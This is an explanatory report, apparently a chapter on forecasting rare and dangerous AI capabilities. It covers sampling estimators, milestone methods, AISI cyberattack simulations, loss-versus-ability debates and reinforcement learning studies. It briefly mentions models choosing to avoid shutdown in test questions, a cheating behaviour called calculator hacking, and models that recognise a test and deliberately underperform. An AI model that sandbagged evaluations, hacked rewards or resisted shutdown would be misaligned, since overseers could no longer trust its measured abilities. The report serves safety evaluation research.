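In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) estimated very low success rates by sampling many more answers per question than an ordinary test does. Their method, PassUntil, has the model generate answers to a question and checks each one until a fixed number, r, have passed. If this takes K tries, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 tries. Some of their small models had success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

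They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, each on a different mixture of text and code. They then forecast the 2.4B model's success rate from models of up to 1.5B, using this formula for a model with N parameters:

success rate = e^(−c / N^α)

Because questions differ in difficulty, the more careful version of the forecast fits c and α to each question separately and averages the results. On some hard questions, the small models succeeded too rarely for a fit. For these, Hu and colleagues extrapolated the loss on the reference answer and converted it to a success rate, using the relation they had found on easier questions.

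The probability of one reference answer can be far lower than the chance of success. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the negative logarithm of the success rate was about 0.22 times the total loss on the reference program. If that loss is 50, the reference program has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², but by this relation the model would still solve the problem about once in 60,000 tries, since many different programs pass the same tests.

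| Test (model series) | Forecast, one curve for the whole test | Forecast, one curve per question | Actual, 2.4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (first) | 6.55% | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (second) | 5.19% | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Date Understanding (second) | 0.377% | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Emoji Movie (second) | 0.238% | 0.311% | 0.261% |

The paper's best-known result, a deviation of 0.05%, comes from the first row. On Emoji Movie, where the model guesses a film from a string of emoji, the careful forecast was 19% too high and did worse than the simple one. Even so, a 19% error is small for success rates too low for most tests to detect.

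However, the 2.4B target model has only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest fitted model, the 1.5B, and took about 2.6 times as much computation to train. Hu and colleagues also tried eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, success rates rose increasingly faster than the formula predicted, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. On the other three, at least one of the two smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries.

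Stopping at the first success also biases the estimate upward. The estimate is then 1/K, where K is the number of attempts, and lucky early successes raise the average. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, such estimates average about 7 in 1,000. They average about three times the true rate when it is 6% and more than eleven times when it is 1 in 100,000. The bias is therefore proportionally largest for the weakest models, which makes the curve look flatter than it is. Scoring the large model by the same rule hides the bias, because the forecast and the result can agree while both are too high. An evaluator can remove the bias by continuing until r successes, with r fixed in advance at two or more, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead.

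Forecasters can also try to predict the results of very many attempts from the results of a few, which the pass@k scaling laws in the previous section don't do. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) warns that the standard methods of fitting curves for this purpose have statistical flaws that make their predictions less accurate.

### Splitting the task into milestones

Generating 100,000 short programs takes little compute, but running 100,000 network attacks of several hours each takes a lot. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of fallback methods for long tasks as part of the company's tests for dangerous capabilities. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues explain and test the two most important methods.

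The evaluator first runs the whole task several times. If the model never succeeds, the evaluator splits the task into milestones that it has to pass in order. To open a Bitcoin wallet, for example, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. The chance of completing the task is then

P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × P(milestone 3, given 1 and 2)

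To measure each factor, the evaluator starts the agent many times from a state where the earlier milestones are already complete. A person can prepare that state, or the evaluator can save it from a run where the model got that far on its own.

Suppose a task has two milestones, and the model passes each 1 time in 20. It completes the whole task 1 time in 400, so 100 full runs have only a 22% chance of including a success. About 95 of them will fail at the first milestone and give no information about the second. Testing each milestone 100 times takes roughly the same computation, since each is only part of the task. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating*, a longer post by the same team, describes a simulation of this example in which the variance of the milestone estimate was 9.5 times lower than that of the full-run estimate.

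The formula is exact only if the agent can't skip or reorder milestones and the prepared states resemble those it would reach by itself. If success at one milestone depends on how the agent passed the last one, the product can be badly wrong. Suppose a model finds a good plan in one run out of ten and passes all four milestones of a task, but passes none in the other nine runs. Its true success rate is 10%. If the evaluator starts each milestone from a neutral, human-written state, the model has to find the plan again each time, so it passes each milestone 10% of the time and the product is 1 in 10,000.

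The estimate can also be too high, because a person's careful preparation may prevent problems that the model's own sloppy early work would have caused later.

### Measuring expert help

If the model couldn't pass a milestone at all, DeepMind's next fallback was a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes N possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable under the model. An expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. The further down that action is, the more help the expert has given. Picking the action at position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. To convert the help into a success rate, the evaluator multiplies together the values of 1/(i(i + 1)) from all the steps.

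If the expert picks the model's third choice and then its first, the estimated success rate is 1/12 × 1/2, or 1 in 24. The formula is flawed because it halves the estimate even when the model's first choice is right. For an agent whose first choice is right at each of 20 steps, it gives a success rate of about 1 in a million, although such an agent would probably succeed nearly every time.

Højmark and colleagues show that no conversion from bits to success rates can fix this. Each trivial step added to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", counts as at least one more bit of help but barely changes the chance of success. With enough of these steps, the easy task's bit count reaches that of a hard task, so the same number of bits corresponds to two very different success rates.

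The final fallback was to multiply the probabilities the model gives to each action in a human-written solution. As in the HumanEval example above, the product may be many orders of magnitude below the true success rate.

### How far off the estimates were

Højmark and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones, such as writing small programs or solving logic puzzles. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. They ran each whole task 100 times to find its actual success rate, and tested each milestone 100 times. For the expert method, the researchers guided three runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step. The table gives results for six of the tasks. A run counts as a success if its final answer was right.

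| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a small program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Solve puzzles hidden in a series of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Work out who gave no Secret Santa gift | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Use a Fibonacci number in two calculations | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
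| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimate was too low on all ten tasks, by an average of about 14 percentage points. On seven, the actual rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. The expert method was also too low on every task, usually by much more, and its estimates had little relation to the actual rates. The doubling task shows why. It has eight milestones, and eight correct first choices give the table's estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%.

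When the researchers counted a run only if it passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the milestone estimates fitted nine of the ten tasks. So the estimates had been too low mainly because agents found other routes to the right answer. In one calculation, for example, the agent used marathons per hour instead of the expected kilometres per hour.

The exception was the task of modifying a program, where the starting point for the second milestone made a large difference. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor work, and continuing from these gave an estimate of 0.1%. Starting from a human-written solution instead gave 4.3%. The actual rate under the strict count was 1%, about ten times the first estimate and a quarter of the second.

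The researchers suggested replacing the expert method with one that counts how many of the proposed actions would make progress. If 3 out of 10 would, the step is given a 30% chance of success, and the estimate is the product of these chances across the steps. This method gave an estimate of 98% on the doubling task, but its estimate of 24% on the freon task was still far off. It also assumes that an agent never recovers from a bad action.

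This is good evidence that the expert formula does not work, but weaker evidence about how large the milestone method's error is on dangerous tasks. The methods are meant for success rates too low to see in ordinary tests, and nine of the ten tasks had rates of 25% or more. On the one task where success was rare, the milestone estimate was about thirty times too low.

### How many attempts a record of failures covers

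DeepMind also used milestones to set upper limits on success rates. Two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of a task's four milestones, and Phuong and colleagues reported with 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the whole task in one trial was below 1 in 2,700. Ten failures at the whole task would have given a limit of only about 31% at the same confidence level. The lower limit comes from multiplying the milestones' success probabilities, so it depends on the assumptions behind that multiplication.

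An attacker won't stop after one trial, so the chance of eventual success depends heavily on how much progress each failure destroys. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 1 time in 1,000 and makes 100 attempts at individual milestones in total. If it keeps every milestone it has passed, it is more than 30,000 times as likely to finish as it would be if each failure sent it back to the beginning.

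Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, applied this to DeepMind's forty failures. They found that the record supports a claim, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent's chance of finishing is at most 1% for up to 185 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start, but only up to 10 if it keeps its progress.

Both numbers are also based on the assumptions that the agent can't find another route or improve as it goes, and that it succeeds no more often in real use than it did from the prepared states. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues acknowledge that the milestone tests don't check this. In computer intrusions, attackers often keep stolen passwords or access after a failed step, so the smaller number is probably the better guide for them.

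### What evaluators report now

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs agents through whole simulated attacks and counts the steps they complete. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and another is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The agent has to continue from its own work, so the count doesn't depend on whether a prepared starting state is realistic. But there's no reliable formula for converting the count into a success rate.

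AISI reports complete successes alongside the average number of steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. A model that always stopped at step 22 would have the same average and never succeed. A forecaster therefore needs the number of steps completed in each run and where each run stopped. If every run stops at the same step, one new skill may be enough to finish the attack, and the average can't be used to predict when that will happen.

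Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI found that a later version of the same model finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if both versions had the same true rate.

The result also depends heavily on how long evaluators let the agent work. In AISI's simulations, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest and hardest ones first, and AISI found that newer models gain the most from a higher limit. A forecaster who compares generations at one low limit can therefore underestimate both the newest model and the rate of progress. AISI now plots steps completed against tokens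 spent, which makes it easier to see whether a model had stopped making progress or had only run out of tokens.

For single outputs rather than long tasks, researchers have borrowed methods from engineers who study rare failures. In importance sampling, the tester changes the inputs or the model so that the rare event happens often, then corrects for the change. If an event is 100,000 times as likely in the altered set-up, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of an event. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared this with a method that extrapolates from the model's internal scores. In small language models, importance sampling did better, and both methods beat plain sampling.

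Finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour efficiently is still hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests algorithms that try to do this for behaviours such as swearing or suddenly switching language. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, in which the tester samples until the behaviour appears and then fine-tunes the model on those examples. That baseline only works if the tester can already find the behaviour by sampling, so it doesn't help with an attack that has never succeeded.

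### From a small test to a large number of uses

A model that behaved well in a thousand test conversations may still produce something dangerous in one of the billions it has after release. The cause can be an unusual request or an unlikely random sample of tokens. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) classifies recent methods partly by which of these causes they study. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses both.

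One method estimates, for each test request, the probability that the model's reply will show the unwanted behaviour. This is the request's elicitation probability, and it can be 1 in 10,000 even if the model refused the request in every test. The method then uses the highest of these probabilities to estimate how the maximum grows as the number of requests increases.

Suppose that the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.034% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1.8%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm halves when the number of requests grows tenfold. If it keeps halving, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 14%, and the worst in 100,000 about 37%. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. A branch of statistics that studies the largest values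 in a sample gives reasons to expect this pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

Tests of the forecasts used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful reply or of a keyword in it. When 900 requests were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolates from the average request.

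Another test used multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as avoiding a shutdown, and varied the instructions that a business might give the model. The average error for the worst case was 5 percentage points. A model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

Many requests that are each unlikely to produce a harmful reply can together pose more danger than the single worst request. If each of a million requests has a 1-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 requests.

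The sets they forecast were at most a thousand times the size of the test set. They also assumed that later requests would be the same kind as the test requests, which would not be true if attackers learned from their failures. Each curve is based on only ten values, so an unusual request in the test set can move the forecast a lot.

The curve forecasts what happens as people send more requests to a model whose abilities stay the same, not how the next model will behave. To apply it to the next model, a developer has to measure the elicitation probabilities again on that model, which is impossible until it exists. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more precise way to measure such probabilities. That could improve the starting point of the curve, but it wouldn't show how the probabilities change from one generation to the next.

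Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an OpenAI method that uses an older model's conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave, though only after the new model has been trained. They have the new model write the next reply in real conversations with the older one, then count how often it misbehaves. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was on a type of cheating called calculator hacking, which it predicted would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation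 and the live system.

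## How later training changes what the likelihood signal means

Researchers tested most of the likelihood forecasts described so far on pretrained models. Anyone using a model to do harm would choose one that had also gone through reinforcement learning, and would give it tools and time to reason. Likelihoods measured after pretraining therefore help forecast danger only if they predict what the model can do after the later training. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal measurements that allow a rough check of this.

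### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and most other techniques as ways of harnessing it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare their models by this loss and to use it in shared safety standards.

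GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing major results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

These numbers are close together because they are averages per token. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 0.37, and a loss of 0.76 means a probability of 0.47. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that difference adds up to 23 units of log-likelihood, so the stronger model gives the passage about ten billion times the probability that the weaker model does.

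The loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent rate and nearly three years at the earlier one. Only a few models have come out since the rate changed, so even a forecaster who knew exactly which loss brings a dangerous ability would be unsure of the date.

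Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a more basic objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades. He says that no one on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The objection is fair for the 0.76 figure, which OpenAI published after the model had produced its results. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is at least a prediction, but "transformative" is too vague to check. Pachocki also suggests, more specifically, that a burst of breakthroughs in pretraining methods could come as early as 2027, but he calls this only conceivable.

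### Models with equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples from OpenAI. The table compares them with scores from Epoch AI, a research group whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

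| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3 on Anthropic's index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic chose these examples and built one of the indices, but the gaps are nearly the same in Epoch AI's public scores.

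The Chinese company DeepSeek provides an even cleaner case. It made its reasoning model R1 by further training the same pretrained model that underlies V3. Epoch AI gives V3 a score of 133.1, R1 139.7 and a later version of R1 142.0. No measurement of the pretrained model, whether of its loss, its answer margins or its rare successes, could have distinguished these three, because all of them were built from it.

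Lower loss still seems to go with greater ability when the later training is similar. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both trained without the large-scale reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3, and the GPT model with the lower loss scores about ten points higher than the other.

Models can become much more capable over several years while their losses stay similar. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses. Epoch AI scores them at 126 and 153. The losses may look similar partly because the tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and losses per token aren't comparable across tokenizers. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all came after the change, so comparing them is safer.

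### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

To measure the gap, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models with public files, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model, adjusted it for differences between tokenizers, and fitted this formula:

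score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Here the score is Epoch AI's index, and c is how much it rises per year among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated c at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the score at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as theirs, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

A conversion from loss to ability goes out of date. If a forecaster fits the relation on models from early 2025 and applies it to a model released eighteen months later, the forecast will be about 10 points too low, which is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A forecast that is too low could miss a dangerous capability.

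The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90, but Ivanov fitted three constants to 19 models and did not use them to predict later ones. The release date also reflects everything that improved over those eighteen months. Developers may have got better at reinforcement learning, but they may also have added more worked solutions to the pretraining text, which could raise ability on hard problems while barely changing the loss on ordinary text. So we can't attribute all 6.9 points to later training.

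One criticism of OpenAI's curve is that it uses only code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did. This is less worrying because Ivanov got nearly the same estimate when measuring the loss on web pages or a miscellaneous mixture instead. Memorisation is also unlikely, because all the test text was newer than the models' training data.

The rate seems to differ between companies. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when companies began to focus on reinforcement learning. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread, that this was really an acceleration of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning arrived later there. If so, a forecaster who had studied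 only Anthropic's models up to mid-2025 would have had no sign of how much faster they were about to improve.

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but METR found no matching acceleration in Epoch AI's index or its own index, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived. A fall of 0.01 in the loss corresponded to about 6 points on the index at OpenAI's earlier rate, but corresponds to only about 1 point at the recent rate. Because this ratio has changed so much, it is a poor basis for predicting how far the index will rise if the loss falls by another 0.06.

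### Limits based on loss

Pachocki's proposal depends on the same conversion. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. A limit on loss works only if models within it still lack the dangerous ability after all their later training.

If Ivanov's estimate also holds for the leading closed models, capping the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate would carry over neatly, especially with a cap in place, because developers could then improve their models only through later training and more computation at the time of use. The 52% figure describes a period when they could also improve pretraining.

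Kaplan warns that a limit would encourage companies to scale up reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*. He also warns that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train (reported in Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

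Companies could also change a model's loss without changing its abilities, by changing how they set up training or format the test text. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be very capable. Once a limit depends on the loss, developers have a reason to make the model look worse than it is, which would mislead anyone using the loss as an early warning.

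Comparing companies' results would need a shared test. Each company now measures its models' loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared with the same loss at Anthropic. Only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, and even those depend on the text each company chose.

### What reasoning adds to the probability of an answer

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. A simple calculation shows how later training can raise the success rate a great deal without adding any knowledge.

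When a model writes out its working before it answers, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = P(good working) × P(right | good working) + P(bad working) × P(right | bad working)

Suppose a pretrained model produces good working 10% of the time. It answers correctly 95% of the time after good working and 2% of the time after bad working, so its overall success rate is 11%. If reinforcement learning then raises the rate of good working to 80% and changes nothing else, the success rate rises to 76%. The probability the model gives to the right answer immediately after the question, before any working, may not have changed.

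This is probably a large part of why o1 and GPT-4o differ so much at equal loss. It also suggests a better measurement, which is to give the pretrained model some good working and check how probable the right answer becomes. If the answer is still improbable, the model lacks knowledge or skill that more of its own reasoning may not supply. If the answer becomes very probable, the model lacks the habit of producing good working, which reinforcement learning is good at teaching.

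METR's researchers have a similar explanation for the 2026 mismatch, though they present it as a hypothesis. Techkoll reports that they suspect models differ in how well they turn extra output into better answers, and that this skill raises benchmark scores but isn't reflected in the loss.

Likelihoods measured after reinforcement learning can also be misleading. Suppose a pretrained model spreads its probability evenly over ten correct ways to write a program, and after reinforcement learning it nearly always writes one of them. If the reference solution is one of the other nine, its likelihood falls sharply even though the model has become more reliable.

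### When equal loss does mean equal ability

As described earlier, Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same text had about the same benchmark scores at the same loss, whatever their size. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) examined which choices matter by comparing many models' loss on general text with their loss on test tasks. The pretraining data largely determined the relation between the two losses. The relation changed little with model size, training settings, or a switch between two very different designs, the transformer and the state-space model Mamba.

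This is consistent with Kaplan's examples, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared pretrained models before any reinforcement learning. But it narrows the conditions under which a forecaster can rely on loss. Two models with equal loss should have about equal ability if they trained on the same mixture of text and then went through the same later training. Small models that a developer trains for a forecast can meet both conditions, but successive flagship models almost never do, because companies change the text and the later training with each generation.

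A forecaster inside a company can partly avoid this problem by training the small models with the planned reinforcement learning too, then fitting the curve to their scores after that training. The forecast then accounts for the later training directly. But it assumes that large models gain as much from it as small ones do, and small models that never succeed may gain nothing.

### Whether reinforcement learning only makes rare answers common

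If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it already gave occasionally, forecasters have a good early signal. They could sample the pretrained model thousands of times, note which tasks it ever solves, and expect the model to solve those tasks reliably after reinforcement learning.

The way training usually works gives a reason to expect this. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the training program makes the successful ones more probable. If the model succeeds one time in ten, a group of 16 attempts has an 81% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is only 1.6%, and when all 16 attempts fail there is usually nothing to reinforce.

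In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained models, usually called base models, with copies that had gone through reinforcement learning. They tested both on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained copies did much better with a single attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

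The base model and its trained copy each had 1,024 attempts at every problem in AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The base model solved 23 problems, and the trained copy solved 19 of those and no others.

On two of the problems, answers from the copy trained with reinforcement learning were about as probable under the base model as the more probable of the base model's own answers. This suggests that the training had concentrated the model on paths that were already likely. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, let a model solve problems that the base model could not.

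Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *The Invisible Leash*. Reinforcement learning enabled models to solve some new problems, but usually fewer than they lost the ability to solve.

Some of the base models' successes in the competition results may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer, though models don't guess evenly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had another model check the reasoning and counted an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts.

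Luck can't explain all of the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues manually checked some of the models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning. They saw the same pattern on programming tests, which a lucky guess almost never passes.

Other experiments fit less well with the idea that a base model's rare successes limit what later training can achieve. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) ran reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, far longer than most academic studies, using a wide range of tasks including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model never solved, even with many attempts. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests where it was already strong, training produced little or no gain when many attempts were allowed.

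In *DELTA-Code*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose families of programming problems that the starting model never solved in a large number of samples. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, first rewarding partial progress, such as passing some of a program's tests, and later only full success. After a long stretch with almost no reward, accuracy on some families jumped to nearly 100%. A forecaster who had looked only for complete successes in the starting model would have predicted that reinforcement learning could not teach it to solve these problems.

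These results can be reconciled. Reinforcement learning needs some success to build on, but that success can come from partial credit, and a long training run makes far more attempts than any test of the base model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial problems so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning extended what a model could do only when the training problems were hard for it but not out of reach.

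A rare success in a base model is therefore much more informative to a forecaster than no successes at all. If the model solves a task once in a thousand attempts and a program can check the result, the developer should expect reinforcement learning to make success common. If every attempt fails, the developer should look for partial progress before treating the result as reassuring.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, come closest to testing this as a forecast. They fine-tuned hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on worked solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning. A model's ordinary score before reinforcement learning was often a misleading guide to its score afterwards. Its success over many attempts and its loss on unseen worked solutions predicted the later score considerably better. This is encouraging for likelihood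 measurements, but the study covered only mathematics and one method of reinforcement learning.

The evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics, puzzles and short programs, where a computer can easily grade thousands of attempts. Training on computer break-ins that take hours provides few attempts to learn from, but each attempt offers many partial successes to reward, such as a stolen password or a new foothold. It isn't known which of these matters more. Sampling also has a weakness after later training, because a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, so a low success rate may not mean it lacks the ability.

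## Cases where early signals did and did not foretell later abilities

Forecasters can judge how far to trust rare successes and rising probabilities by checking what followed them in past cases. For each case, they need to know what the weaker model did, what the later model did, and whether anyone committed to a forecast in between, because a signal found only after the ability appeared is less convincing.

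| | Later model has the ability | Later model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal rises in the weaker models | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| Signal stays flat or falls | Miss | Correct silence |

The record on dangerous abilities is short, so it helps to start with harmless ones.

### GPT-4's coding score

The best-documented forecast dates from the training of GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. Shortly after the training run began, the company predicted the model's final loss on its internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It then predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval's programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The second prediction used this formula:

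−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants fitted to the smaller models. The average is over the problems in a group. If C is scaled so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, the forecast for GPT-4 is α.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average negative natural log of the pass rate is 4.2 for a model with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and 3.0 for one with a thousandth. Each tenfold increase in compute divides this average by 1.4, so it falls to about 1.1 after three more increases, at GPT-4's compute. The typical pass rate therefore rises from 5% with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to about 33% with all of it.

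OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI plotted, was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

This is a correct alarm of the strongest kind, with a number, a named model and a date. But it relied on models succeeding at least occasionally. The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI restricted it to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large sample. The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems, which are the ones most like a dangerous ability that no current model has.

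The "GPT-4 Technical Report" forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on a subset of the HumanEval coding problems, but not its ordinary score on the whole test, which was 67%. The average logarithm doesn't determine the share of problems solved. Two groups of problems can have the same average logarithm but different shares solved if one has uniform pass rates and the other mixes very high with very low ones.

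### A falling trend that reversed

The same OpenAI report includes a less favorable example, a task called Hindsight Neglect, in which the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He wins, but taking the bet was a mistake because he would lose $46.70 on average. Before this question, the prompt gives ten solved examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so a model can match all ten answers based only on whether the person won.

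Accuracy on one task fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% in GPT-4. A forecaster who extended the downward trend would have expected GPT-4 to get nearly every question wrong. OpenAI presented this result as an example of how hard some abilities are to predict.

The Hindsight Neglect task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. They tested models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. They suggest that small models can only guess on Hindsight Neglect, while larger ones pick up the misleading pattern and become consistently wrong.

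If that is right, the falling score was a sign of learning. A model that gets only 10% of two-choice questions right is getting a lot of information out of them and using it badly, since guessing would get about half right. Both look like failure on a plot of successes.

### What happened to the other prize tasks

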